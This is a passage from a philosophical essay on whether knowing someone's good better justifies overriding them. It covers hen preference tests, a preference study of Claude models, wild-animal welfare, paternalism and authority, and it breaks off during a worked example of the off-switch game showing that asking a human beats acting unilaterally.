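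Different tests can also give different results. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), Dawkins found that hens chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), hens entered cages so small that they could hardly turn round, as long as there was litter to stand on. But in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (1987), Lagadic and Faure trained hens to work for what they wanted and found that litter had a low priority compared with space. A farmer who could afford only one improvement would therefore choose litter if guided by the first method and space if guided by the second. The results may differ partly because a hen in the first kind of test only has to walk through a door, whereas a hen in the second has to learn a task that has nothing to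 do with litter.

Researchers have recently used choices and prices to study language models, which can say what they want, although it is unclear how much weight their statements deserve. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let them move between four rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The favourite topics made up on average 55% of the letters that Claude Sonnet 4 read, 42% for Claude Opus 4 and 26% for the older Sonnet 3.7, where 25% would be chance. When the favourite room cost ten times as many coins to enter as the critical one, the share fell to 28% for Sonnet 4 and 36% for Opus 4. When the critical room instead paid ten times as many coins, both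 Sonnet models read more letters there than in any other room. In a second experiment, the models answered a questionnaire about well-being, and trivial changes to the instructions altered their scores. Opus 4's average, on a scale from 42 to 294, rose from 178 to 204 when it had to put its answers in a block of code. Tagliabue and Dung did not test whether the models have any welfare, and they are uncertain whether their experiments measured it. They also note that they never told the models what the coins were worth, and that a model could collect coins by entering a room without reading anything.

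### Healthy, and with what they want

Even a perfect record of an animal's choices would leave out part of what is good for it. In *Using behaviour to assess animal welfare* (2004), Dawkins proposes assessing an animal's welfare by asking whether it is healthy and whether it has what it wants. Health alone isn't enough. Migratory birds caged with plenty of food and water can stay perfectly healthy, but in autumn they become restless and repeatedly try to escape.

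Dawkins would judge a behaviour by what it does to the animal's health and whether the animal will work for the chance to do it. This standard avoids the assumption that whatever is natural is good, since being chased by a predator is natural but bad for the prey. It also applies to behaviour that seems unhealthy. Some stabled horses repeatedly bite wooden doors, which looks like a sign of distress, but Dawkins reports that the habit is associated with fewer stomach ulcers, possibly because it makes the horse swallow more saliva.

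Sometimes the two parts of the standard support each other. Lame broiler chickens, offered food in two colours, learn to choose the colour that contains a painkiller, but healthy ones don't. A vet who sees a bird limp can therefore be fairly confident that it wants relief. Dawkins adds that this doesn't strictly prove the bird feels pain as people do, since one could build a machine that chose its own lubricant in the same way.

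An animal's welfare is harder to judge when the indicators seem to conflict. Dawkins and her colleagues kept pairs of hens for five days in boxes with two compartments. The first compartment always held food, water and a nest box. The second had a bare wire floor for some pairs, and wood shavings and sprouting wheat for others. Hens with the shavings and wheat spent more time in the second compartment, but they also had higher levels of a stress hormone in their droppings, and their eggshells lost more thickness. If we simply counted indicators, we would conclude by two to one that the hens were better off with bare wire. Dawkins gives priority to what the hens wanted, and suggests that the other two measures showed only that they were more excited.

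That is plausible, because the same hormones rise when animals eat and mate. But if we always interpret the other measurements by the animal's preference, no measurement could show that it had chosen badly. Thinner shells might be an early sign of ill health, and health is half of Dawkins's own standard. The conflict doesn't seem typical, though. In several experiments, Nicol found that hens were calmer when handled and less physiologically stressed in the environments they preferred.

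### When a keeper knows better

A dog will eat chocolate, which can poison it, and will struggle against a vaccination that may save its life. The vet knows better than the dog for the same reason that Ron's doctor knew better than Ron, who asked for the wrong drug. Ron's doctor could have tried explaining, but the vet can't tell the dog about distemper, so she has to either override it or let it run the risk. When the expert was dealing with a person, the best reply was often that she should share what she knew and let that person decide, but that reply isn't available here.

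Animals' choices can mislead an observer for several reasons. One, which the dog illustrates, is that animals respond mostly to what is about to happen. They can sometimes wait for a larger reward. Nicol describes hens that could peck one key for 3 seconds of food after a 2-second delay, or another for 22 seconds of food after a 6-second delay, and they generally chose the longer wait. But 4 extra seconds is much shorter than the months between an injection and the disease it prevents, and a dog cannot find out that the injection and the disease are connected.

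Animals may also avoid things just because they are unfamiliar. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outside run. Hens that had lived in cages came to prefer the run only after they had got used to it. An experimenter who stopped after the first trial could have reported that caged hens like their cages. Khader's advice to be suspicious of preferences formed in bad conditions applies well to these hens, for whom better conditions were easy to provide.

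Hunger and other passing states change what an animal chooses. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, a review of ways to measure suffering in laboratory animals, mentions another of Dawkins's findings, that hens normally preferred a cage with litter and no food to one with a wire floor and food, but chose the wire floor after going without food. Neither choice was a mistake, but a keeper who saw only the hungry hens would badly underestimate how much hens care about litter.

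Finally, a choice shows only that an animal likes one thing better than another. As *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* notes, an animal that prefers some item doesn't necessarily suffer without it. A lack of preference doesn't show that both options are good, either. Dawkins was surprised in 1977 to find that hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a large indoor pen. That could mean that the cage was as good as the pen, that the pen was as bad as the cage, or that the hens didn't notice much difference.

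We can fill some of these gaps without a choice test. Egg producers used to argue that caged hens adapt to the lack of room. Nicol found that hens flapped their wings and shook themselves less in smaller enclosures, which proves little by itself. But when she released hens after one or two months of confinement, they stretched and flapped far more than usual. This suggests that they had not adapted and that their urge to move had been building up all along, as hunger does.

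A keeper or vet can know an animal's good better than its behaviour on a given day would suggest. The evidence is usually something other people can check, such as a blood test, a second trial or what the animal does when it gets out. Keepers go wrong when they rely on their own tastes instead, as people do when they restrict a stranger's options. Many free-range chickens rarely leave their houses, and some never do. Dawkins and her colleagues found that the chickens are much more likely to come out if there are trees nearby, and that they gather underneath them. Someone who pictures a chicken's good life as a sunny open meadow might think the chickens that stay inside don't know what is good for them.

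Hens can make this mistake too. In one of Nicol's experiments, hens learned that food of one colour tasted bitter and food of another colour was good. Some of their chicks learned the same thing, while others learned the reverse. A hen stayed calm while she watched the first group feed. When the second group appeared to eat the colour she had found bitter, she became agitated and called and scratched more, although that colour had always been good for them. Both groups of chicks behaved alike, so the hen was judging their food entirely by her own experience.

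### Are wild animals' lives worth living?

Choice tests rank the things an animal can have, but they can't show whether its life as a whole is good for it, because no animal can try not existing and compare. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in *Wild animal ethics*, thinks it is far from clear that wild animals' lives are good, though most people assume they are. Many species produce hundreds or thousands of young and leave them to fend for themselves, so the vast majority of wild animals die within days of birth. Those that survive face hunger, disease, injury and predators. Sebo says we should take seriously the possibility that some wild animals would be better off never existing.

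Some people go further and conclude that humans should intervene, even by killing animals that are struggling to stay alive. Sebo explains how a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might reach this conclusion. If killing predators reduced suffering overall, then, other things being equal, we ought to kill them. If wild animals suffered more than they enjoyed and nothing could change that, we might even have to pave over much more of nature so that fewer of them were born. But Sebo recommends caution, because such projects could have effects nobody can predict or control.

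A mouse in an owl's claws fights to get away, so it seems to have a very strong preference for staying alive. A defender of intervention can answer that natural selection would have produced the same struggle in a mouse whose life was mostly misery, since mice that gave up easily would have left fewer young. The defender then claims to know better than the mouse's behaviour shows whether its life is worth living. This is an extreme form of the argument from superior knowledge, because the mouse can't be consulted and overriding its apparent preference can't be undone.

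He would need to know a great deal. Imagine a pair of fish that produce 1,000 young. If the population is stable, 2 survive on average to replace their parents and 998 die early. Suppose that each survivor's life is worth 100 units of welfare and each early death costs 1. The total is

2 × 100 − 998 × 1 = −798.

If each early death costs only 0.1, because it is quick or because a newly hatched fish feels very little, the total is

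2 × 100 − 998 × 0.1 = 100.2.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth or whether a hatchling can feel anything, but the answers determine whether this family of fish is a disaster or a success.

Even the gloomy total wouldn't justify killing the survivors, since it is based on the assumption that their lives are good. It would at most be a reason to prevent so many young from hatching. Doing so wouldn't override any hatchling's struggle to live, though it might frustrate the parents. People who conclude from the misery of most animals that a particular adult deer would be better off dead are making a mistake about averages, and acting on it would harm the deer.

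Animals that survive early life may experience a good deal of pleasure. Nicolas Delon (2022), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, a commentary on Kyle Johannsen's book of the same name, quotes Johannsen's examples, which include playing, grooming one another, caring for a family, and finding and eating food. Johannsen thinks the good experiences may well outweigh the bad for animals that live long enough to enjoy such things, though he adds that a life worth living isn't necessarily a flourishing one. His reply is persuasive about elephants and crows, but it doesn't apply to a hatchling that a bigger fish eats on its first morning.

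Delon thinks that counting pleasures also leaves out agency, by which he means an animal's capacity to control what it does in matters that concern it, without necessarily reflecting on them. People value this capacity in themselves, including in the many things they do without deliberating, so he sees no good reason to ignore it in other animals. Animals often seem to value it too, since they will give up some pleasure to gain some control. He concludes that a minimum of freedom is a basic condition of an animal's well-being, either as part of it or as an irreplaceable means to it.

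Delon worries that spreading genes through a wild population to remove its capacity for pain might also dull the animals' pleasures and weaken their control over their own lives. Marc Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, has a related worry about changing what animals want. He imagines a dog whose owner arranges brain surgery so that it wants a walk only once a week. If the dog stayed healthy and just as satisfied as before, it would meet Dawkins's standard, which is that an animal is healthy and has what it wants. Wilcox argues that the surgery still harms the dog, because it bypasses the dog's own part in forming its desires. He admits that he starts from an intuition, and some readers won't share it. But the case shows that a keeper could meet the standard by changing the animal instead of its living conditions.

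Someone who values wild animals' agency can still support intervening in their lives. Delon points out that hunger, injury and predators also restrict an animal's freedom, and that some interventions, such as vaccination, can increase it. He accepts that a large enough benefit could justify some loss of freedom. His argument adds that loss to the harms an intervener should weigh, but it doesn't show that wild animals' lives are worth living, and an animal that dies within days hardly has time to exercise any agency.

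The defender of intervention is right that the mouse's struggle is weak evidence that its life is good. Dawkins explains that a healthy animal with no predator in sight may be desperate to find cover, because ancestors who felt that way survived. Its desperation reliably shows that it wants to get under a bush, and it may well be distressed until it does. This doesn't show that the animal has weighed up its life and found it worthwhile, but it doesn't show the opposite either, since natural selection would also make an animal with a delightful life struggle to keep it.

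Human pity is no better as evidence. A person watching the owl sees the worst minute of the mouse's life and none of the nights it spent eating seeds. He may imagine how he would feel in the mouse's place, with a human's dread of death, just as healthy people who imagine being paralysed think mostly of what they would lose. Sebo warns that people may underrate life in the wild by exaggerating how similar animals are to them, or overrate it by exaggerating the differences.

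Smaller judgements are often much safer. Someone who finds a fledgling caught in garden netting knows enough to cut it free, even while it pecks at him. He can't be certain that this is good for it because, as Sebo notes, an animal saved today may die a worse death later. But to kill it for its own good, he would have to know roughly how the rest of its life would go and whether that life would be worth living. He can't learn either from how hard it struggles or how sorry he feels for it.

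## Does knowing better give anyone the right to act?

Someone may know better than another adult what is good for her and still have no right to rescue her after she has told him to mind his own business. This differs from freeing a fledgling from a net, which doesn't require the bird's permission.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes a woman, Fatima, who loves loud live music. Her doctors have warned that she may lose her hearing altogether in the coming year unless she wears earplugs at shows. She has ignored them, and tonight a band she is keen to see is in town. Suppose a friend could make her miss the concert by hiding her keys, and that the first three premises hold: her wish to go does not settle what is good for her, he judges her good better than she does, and hiding the keys would save her hearing while causing her one irritating evening. Premise 4 then implies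 that he may hide them.

### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund calls moving too quickly from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". He used the term in a debate on the website Cato Unbound, in answer to the suggestion that economists should have more votes than other people because they know best what the laws should be. "You might be correct," he wrote, "but what makes you boss?" Someone can be right about what the law should be and still have no claim to rule.

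The argument from superior knowledge does not commit this fallacy, because premise 4 connects knowing better with being allowed to act. But Estlund also doubts the political version of that connection, that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. If that were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule by finding out whether Catholicism was correct. And if Catholics were powerful enough, they would be the only ones who had to decide whether it was. Estlund thinks the principle is no more convincing when applied to economists.

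His own view is that expertise gives someone political authority only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise, not counting people whose views are crazy or vicious. He expects that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test. For example, a reasonable person might suspect that educated people share some bias that outweighs the benefits of their education.

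Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, mentions critics who doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between the views that count and those that don't. The test also seems to miss what is troubling about Fatima's case. Her doctors would pass it, because hardly anyone, perhaps not even Fatima, denies that they know more about ears than she does. But it doesn't follow that they may hide her keys. Experts also don't seem to deserve obedience as a reward for their expertise. Viehoff asks why respecting them should mean obeying them, rather than listening carefully to them or giving them awards.

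### Authority as a service

A more promising approach is to ask what people gain by obeying. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and answers that authority has to be a service to the people under it. Joseph Raz was a legal philosopher, and this has become the most influential modern theory of legitimate authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three main conditions:

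- The subject does better at acting on the reasons she already has if she lets the commands guide her than if she doesn't.
- In this matter, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- The authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.

For Raz, a reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something, whether or not the person knows about it. Viehoff illustrates the theory with a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. The only doctor on board cannot treat him directly but can tell the man in the next seat what to do. The neighbour already has a duty to try to save the passenger, and the best way to do so is to follow the doctor's orders. He therefore ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. If he weighed each order against his own guesses about treatment, he would lose most of the benefit of having a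 doctor there. Raz accordingly holds that a legitimate command gives the subject both a reason to do something and an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on the considerations against it.

The doctor's authority is limited, because he knows how to save the passenger but may have no special insight into whether the neighbour has a duty to try. Similarly, Fatima's doctors can tell her how to protect her hearing, but they have no special training in judging how much her hearing matters compared with the music.

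Raz's second condition is harder for Fatima's friend to meet. People partly create what is valuable in their own lives, by taking up projects and forming relationships, and this sometimes gives them a reason to decide for themselves even if someone else would decide better. Viehoff mentions romantic choices. A matchmaker might pick a better husband for Fatima than she would, but this gives him no authority over whom she marries. Her evening out matters less than a marriage, but its value also depends partly on her. She and her friend agree about the medical facts but disagree about what the music is worth to her, and that is where his claim to authority is weakest.

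Raz added in 2006 that subjects must be able to know who has authority over them. Kirby finds it unclear whether they must also believe it. If belief is required, people can obey and still rely on their own judgement, since it leads them to the authority much as it leads them to trust other people's advice. If belief isn't required, a government with true beliefs about the good life could have authority over citizens who reject those beliefs, and other parts of Raz's work seem to require this. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose between the two readings. Requiring belief is of little help to someone who wants to override people, because most of them don't accept that he knows better. Placani (2021) doubts that even Raz's requirement that authority be knowable is feasible in practice.

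### Choosing an adviser

Viehoff explains that it matters whether subjects can recognise an expert because the expert's directions are meant to make up for the subjects' own unreliable judgement. The directions can't do this if the subjects also lack the judgement needed to find the expert.

Suppose Ursula has a long series of decisions to make about her savings. On her own she gets 80% of them right. A true expert would get 90% right, and a false expert, who sounds just as sure of himself, would get 50% right. She has to choose one adviser and follow him every time. If the probability that she picks a true expert is q, the share of her decisions that will be right, on average, is

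0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q.

This is more than 0.8 only if q is more than 0.75. If she correctly identifies the expert nine times out of ten, following her chosen adviser raises her success rate from 80% to 86%. If she chooses between advisers no better than chance, her success rate falls to 70%, and she should ignore them both, even though one of them knows better than she does.

People with worse judgement have more to gain from following an adviser. If Ursula got only 60% right on her own, she would benefit as long as she had more than a 25% chance of choosing a true expert. But people who are bad at deciding may also be bad at choosing advisers. Viehoff thinks whether they are depends on the subject. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Patients who know no medicine can find out where a doctor trained and how often patients have sued her. On moral questions,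 however, we can check a supposed expert's record only against our own moral views, so we tend to pick experts who agree with us.

Viehoff's main objection to rule by experts is that citizens who disagree about morality will reliably recognise different moral experts, if they recognise any. Rulers would need moral expertise because laws settle which goals must give way to others, as well as telling people how to reach their own. A government also needs authority over most citizens at once. Viehoff concludes that superior knowledge does not normally give anyone political authority where citizens disagree in this way, although voters may still prefer candidates who know what they are doing.

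People don't always need to know why someone deserves their obedience. A small child benefits from obeying her parents simply because they are her parents, even if she has no idea that their judgement is more reliable than hers. But this works only because parents are easy to recognise and usually know better than small children. A policy of obeying anyone in uniform would also be easy to follow, but it would be a good policy only where the uniform was a sign of good judgement.

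### From obedience to force

Viehoff asks whether people have a duty to obey experts, and he explicitly leaves aside whether expertise can help to justify coercion. The two questions can have different answers. Even if Mill's traveller has no duty to obey a stranger who shouts at him to stop before an unsafe bridge, the stranger may still pull him back.

If Fatima's friend hides the keys, she keeps her hearing whether or not she recognises him as an expert. Ursula could lose out by choosing the wrong adviser, but Fatima isn't choosing one, so Viehoff's condition doesn't apply directly to her case.

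But someone still has to decide who knows better, and if the subject doesn't, the person who wants to intervene usually will. That person can feel sure and be wrong, as the officials who took Aboriginal children from their parents were. Suppose we let anyone who feels sure that he knows better take over Ursula's decisions. If q is now the probability that such a person is a true expert, 0.5 + 0.4q of her decisions will again be right, so she gains only if more than three-quarters of the people who feel sure are experts.

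Viehoff's point therefore adds to the practical case for independently checking a claim to know better before anyone uses force. But it does not count against a friend who really does know better, as we assume Fatima's friend does. If hiding the keys is wrong in her case, there must be another reason.

### What is wrong with a successful override?

Several philosophers think that the friend would wrong Fatima even if everything went as he planned. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* (2016) surveys their views. Seana Shiffrin holds that someone acts paternalistically when he substitutes his judgement for another person's on a matter that is hers to control, because he thinks his judgement is better. He can do this without using force. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a man refuses to help someone put up shelves because he thinks she ought to learn carpentry and won't do so without a push. He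 wouldn't be acting paternalistically if he refused because he was busy.

Shiffrin thinks that paternalism need not aim at the other person's good. At a conference, someone starts to ask a question, and another audience member interrupts and asks it for her because he can put it more eloquently. Begon reports that few people would call this paternalism. Whether or not it is, the interruption can be wrong even if it does no harm and gets her a better answer than she would have got on her own, because the question was hers to ask.

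Begon points out that Shiffrin does not explain how to tell which matters are a person's own. That is a serious gap in hard cases, but Fatima's hearing and how she spends her evenings seem to be clear examples of matters that are her own.

Jonathan Quong defines a paternalist as someone who tries to benefit another person because he doubts her ability to decide well or manage the situation, even when she has the relevant information. He may doubt her reasoning, her willpower or her control of her emotions. Quong would count it as paternalism to refuse someone a £50 loan for fear that she will spend it on heroin. Mill's officer isn't a paternalist in this sense, since he thinks only that the traveller has missed a fact. Fatima's friend is, because Fatima knows the facts and he doesn't trust her to weigh them or act on them. Quong objects that paternalism treats an adult as though she could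 not pursue her own good, and so as an inferior.

Peter de Marneffe has two replies, which Begon discusses. First, governments often substitute their judgement for citizens' without being paternalistic, as when they set speed limits, so paternalism isn't uniquely insulting. Second, thinking that someone has made a mistake doesn't mean thinking she is stupid, because everyone makes mistakes. These are good replies to the claim that the friend must look down on Fatima. But they don't show that he may hide her keys, since he could think of her as his equal and still be meddling in something that is none of his business.

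### Bob's refusal

Groll's earlier *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) offers a different explanation, which depends less on insult. Bob has had a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive without an operation to fit a feeding tube. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk and refuses. Carl also refuses the same operation, which he needs too, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor.

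Whoever decides for Carl should still take his refusal seriously. An operation he fights against might traumatise him, and getting his own way may be part of what makes his life go well. These considerations might even outweigh all the others. But they matter because they affect Carl's good, and the person deciding for him has to weigh them against everything else that affects it. Bob's refusal affects his good too, but Bob is also entitled to order his doctor not to operate. Once he has done so, it is no longer up to the doctor to decide what would be best for Bob.

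Groll shows the difference by imagining that the doctor treats Bob as if he were Carl. She weighs Bob's refusal along with the medical facts, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him she has decided against the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can still complain that it was not her decision to make.

This is a serious problem for premise 4. Premise 3 already includes the harm of overriding Bob, such as his distress and the loss of control over his own life. If his refusal mattered only because of that harm, a large enough benefit would justify his doctor in operating. Hardly anyone thinks it would. Raz thought an expert's command could give the subject a reason to set her own opinion aside. Bob's refusal seems to do the reverse, giving his doctor a reason to set her opinion aside even though she knows more.

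Some paternalism seems wrong even where nobody has such a clear right to decide. In another of Groll's examples, Eleanor owns a large company and wants to ban trans fats from its cafeteria, purely for her employees' good. She consults them and imposes the ban even though they unanimously oppose it. Groll thinks she could permissibly have imposed the same ban to save money. The employees have no obvious right to trans fats, so he looks for the wrong in Eleanor's reason, which is that she expects competent adults to judge badly about their own good.

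Cholbi proposes a way to rank paternalistic acts by how deeply they interfere with someone's capacity to choose. A person has to see some options as worth considering, choose between them, and then carry out her choice. A recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink could interfere at any of these stages:

- She could try to keep him from ever finding out why people enjoy alcohol, by controlling what he watches, where he eats and who his friends are.
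- She could let him consider drinking but exaggerate its dangers.
- If he had already decided not to drink, she could hide the fact that a hard-drinking friend had rung to invite him out.

Cholbi thinks the censorship is the most paternalistic of the three, because the mother decides what her son will ever be able to think about. Hiding the call is the least paternalistic, because she is helping him keep to his own decision. So a benefit large enough to justify hiding the call might not justify the censorship. But a less paternalistic act may still be worse overall. For example, tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse than lying to her about how it tastes, although the lie interferes with a more important capacity.

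Cholbi's distinction matters in Fatima's case. If she has resolved to protect her hearing but keeps giving in to temptation, her friend would be helping her carry out her own decision. If she has decided that the music is worth the risk, he would be replacing her decision with his.

### Can a well-supported belief be an insult?

Quong, Groll and Cholbi all object in some way to acting on a low opinion of someone's judgement, but that opinion may be true. Suppose Fatima has promised nine times to take earplugs to a concert and left them at home every time. Her friend expects her to leave them at home again tonight. He only believes what the evidence supports, and she may well expect it too.

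David Enoch, whose view Begon also describes, argues that believing someone deliberates badly does not wrong her. Whether someone can deliberate well is a question of fact, which people should answer from the evidence. In Enoch's view, the paternalist goes wrong only when he lets the answer influence what he does. He holds that other people's autonomy gives us what Raz calls an exclusionary reason not to act on our low opinion of their judgement, however well founded it is.

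Enoch seems right that the belief itself isn't the insult. If it were, the friend could avoid insulting Fatima only by persuading himself that this time she would remember. It also makes sense that one should sometimes disregard a true belief. A juror who knows about a defendant's earlier convictions may have to ignore them, even if they make it more likely that he is guilty. But we can explain why the juror should do so, since a trial is supposed to establish whether the defendant committed this crime, and juries tend to give old convictions too much weight. Enoch needs an equally good explanation of why autonomy should exclude a belief that the friend is weighing correctly.

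Cholbi thinks that respecting people as rational agents means respecting the boundaries between them, and so deferring to their decisions even when they decide imperfectly, as everybody sometimes does. If people had to prove that their judgement was sound before anyone deferred to it, hardly anyone would qualify. This explains why Fatima keeps her right to decide after a few bad decisions. It is less clear why she should keep it if she nearly always decides badly, and Cholbi thinks that paternalism is a powerful but not decisive objection to an act.

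Deciding for someone can also be a way of respecting them. Disability advocates often argue that we should help people with cognitive disabilities make their own decisions instead of deciding for them. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* replies that deciding for people with severe or profound lifelong disabilities often expresses more respect for them. This fits Groll's treatment of Carl, whose doctor would not show him respect by pretending that he had understood the operation.

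### Conly on predictable mistakes

Some philosophers think respect for people's choices is given too much weight. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly argues that people reason much worse than they like to think, and that autonomy isn't valuable enough to justify letting them suffer the consequences. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more, and limit how much they can borrow.

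Her simplest example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe it was antifreeze, she would pull his arm away from his mouth. Letting him drink it out of respect for his decision would be "gratuitous cruelty". She thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same.

Opponents can answer that this man, like Mill's traveller, has only got a fact wrong, so stopping him doesn't go against anything he has decided about how to live. That answer doesn't apply to smokers, who know what is in a cigarette.

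Conly's best argument is her reply that being informed is a matter of degree. A motorcyclist may know the accident figures and still not vividly imagine his life after a serious injury. He "sort of" knows the risk, as most of us do with most of the risks we take. More information won't necessarily help. When Conly wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite decades of warnings, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She adds that we already accept this reasoning about medicines. We require a prescription even when people have plenty of time to read about a drug, because we doubt they would really understand what they read.

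Conly finds no natural boundary between informed and uninformed choices, or between making cigarettes ruinously expensive and banning them, so she proposes a single test. An intervention is acceptable if it gives people more than it takes away, counting psychological and social harms. A seat-belt law would pass easily because it saves lives with only a moment's trouble for drivers, while a law telling people whom to marry would fail because it would make so many of them miserable.

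Conly avoids the expert/boss fallacy. She argues that because everyone makes these mistakes, they don't give any one group a right to rule the others, and she wants an elected government to make the paternalistic laws. A smoker who votes for a ban is partly protecting himself from his own weakness, as he might by asking a friend to hide his cigarettes. But that comparison doesn't fit a smoker who votes against the ban and loses, because he hasn't asked anyone for help.

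Cases where the subject never finds out show the weakness of a pure cost-benefit test. Suppose Bob's doctor could fit the feeding tube while Bob was unconscious for some other reason, and hide it from him permanently. The secrecy would spare Bob distress, so on this test it would make the operation easier to justify. Conly could reply that patients would stop trusting hospitals if such things came to light. That loss of trust would matter, but it can't fully explain why the operation is wrong, because the doctor would be wronging Bob even if nobody else ever found out.

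### Grill on reasons that count for nothing

The other extreme, Feinberg's refusal to limit sufficiently voluntary choices for a person's own good, also has problems. As Grill (2010) explains in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Feinberg gives a person's good no weight at all as a reason for interfering, rather than just holding that her liberty usually outweighs it, so even her certain death would not count. Grill argues that this leads to four unreasonable results, none of which depends on people being wrong about what is good for them.

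Grill begins with a new version of the bridge example. A calm, intelligent and attentive woman wants to live, knows the bridge's general condition, and has concluded that it is safe. We have studied it more thoroughly and are confident that it will collapse. Her choice to cross seems about as voluntary as choices ever are, but she has made one small error that will kill her. Feinberg's view seems to imply that we should let her cross. Grill thinks we obviously should stop her.

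His second objection concerns people who put both themselves and others at risk. Suppose a climber wants to set out in a storm. Stopping her would take away some of her liberty, which we can give a weight of 5. The danger to the people who might have to rescue her has a weight of 4, and the danger to her a weight of 10. She agrees with all these figures but wants to go anyway. The two dangers together outweigh her liberty by 14 to 5. But if we may not count the danger to her, her liberty outweighs the danger to the rescuers by 5 to 4, and we have to let her go.

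Grill also asks why adults may make young teenagers do things for their own good. Many teenagers are substantially autonomous, though less competent than adults. If their liberty matters but can be outweighed by their good, it is hard to see why an adult's good should give others no reason to interfere just because her liberty matters somewhat more.

Finally, on Feinberg's view, a tiny difference in how voluntary a choice is can remove the whole reason to interfere. Suppose a choice is voluntary enough if it scores 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two women are about to take the same deadly risk, and their choices score 69 and 71 because one of them slept a little better. The danger is an overwhelming reason to stop the first woman but no reason to stop the second. Feinberg can require a higher score when the danger is greater, but for each level of danger there will still be a score at which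 the reason suddenly disappears.

Together these objections make it hard to believe that a person's good never counts. They don't apply to Cholbi, who thinks a large enough benefit can justify paternalism. They are a bigger problem for Groll and Enoch, because both hold that a competent person's autonomy can exclude some considerations rather than just outweigh them.

But they have a good answer to the case of the woman on the bridge. She hasn't decided that crossing is worth the risk of death, because she doesn't believe there is such a risk. If we stop her, we overrule her opinion about the planks, not a decision about what her life is worth to her. Bob has considered and answered the question on which he and his doctor disagree. So one can hold that Bob's refusal excludes his doctor's opinion of his good, and still stop the woman. Feinberg can't easily give this answer, because he treats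 her mistake as one of several things that make a choice less voluntary, and her choice is otherwise highly voluntary.

### Which cases divide the two sides?

Both sides would take the antifreeze away, and both would let someone else decide for Carl. Many critics of paternalism can also accept seat-belt laws, because the benefit is large and the interference is slight. De Marneffe thinks having to wear a seat belt doesn't threaten anyone's status as an independent adult.

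They disagree more about laws that affect both people who have made a mistake and people who haven't. Suppose a ban on tobacco helps nine smokers who wish they had never started, but stops a tenth who has thought about the danger and wants to keep smoking his pipe. Conly would compare the total gains and losses, and would probably support the ban. Those who put respect first would say that the pipe smoker still has a complaint, even though the other nine gain. They would look for a policy that helps the nine and leaves him alone, such as a register on which smokers could ask shops not to serve them. Premise 4 can't settle this dispute, because it permits an override only when the person overridden ends up better off, and the pipe smoker may not.

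Fatima and Bob are a better test of the premise, at least if Fatima has decided that the music is worth the risk. Both are competent and informed and have made a decision, and we can stipulate that overriding them would make them better off. Anyone who accepts premise 4 has to say that the friend may hide the keys and the doctor may operate. Conly may not want to go that far, since her stated aim is to save people from grave harm that they would do to themselves only through an error in thinking. If Fatima and Bob have made no such error, and care less about hearing or survival than other people think they should, her argument gives no clear reason to interfere.

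Many people who would never let the doctor operate might still hide the keys once. Hiding the keys takes away one evening, while the doctor would be cutting into Bob's body after he had told her not to. If both reactions are right, Grill is right that a person's good always counts for something, and it may sometimes justify a minor interference with a decision that is theirs to make. But under premise 4, leaving someone better off is always enough to justify overriding them, and Bob's case is a counterexample. Anyone who wants to override a competent adult therefore has to show more than that the adult will benefit. They might show that the adult, like the woman on the bridge, hasn't really decided the question they disagree about, or that the interference is trivial compared with the harm it prevents.

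## When should a better-informed agent obey anyway?

If Bob refuses the feeding tube, his doctor must accept that because the decision is Bob's. Someone who cared only about how Bob's life went would not feel bound by that reason. She might still do best to ask him and accept his answer, because he may know something about his own good that she doesn't.

This matters for premise 3, that acting on the knower's judgement leaves the subject better off. The knower can usually ask the subject, so an override should be compared with asking as well as with doing nothing. An override that is better than doing nothing may still leave the subject worse off than asking would have.

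### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a simple model of this choice, in which the better-informed agent is a robot and a person can switch it off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

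Suppose Leo is in hospital with a broken hip, and his daughter Nora has found a ground-floor flat near her own. She can rent it and move his things in before he comes out, or she can describe it to him and do whatever he decides, or she can forget about it. She wants only what is good for him. The move is worth U to Leo, which is positive if it would be good for him and negative if it would be bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. Nora doesn't know U and has to estimate it.

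If Leo judges rightly, he accepts the move when U is positive and refuses it when U is negative, so asking him can't turn out worse than either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever Nora believes about U, even if she is almost sure that the flat would suit him. If she thinks U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better.

Say that the move is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Moving him without asking yields, on average,

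0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

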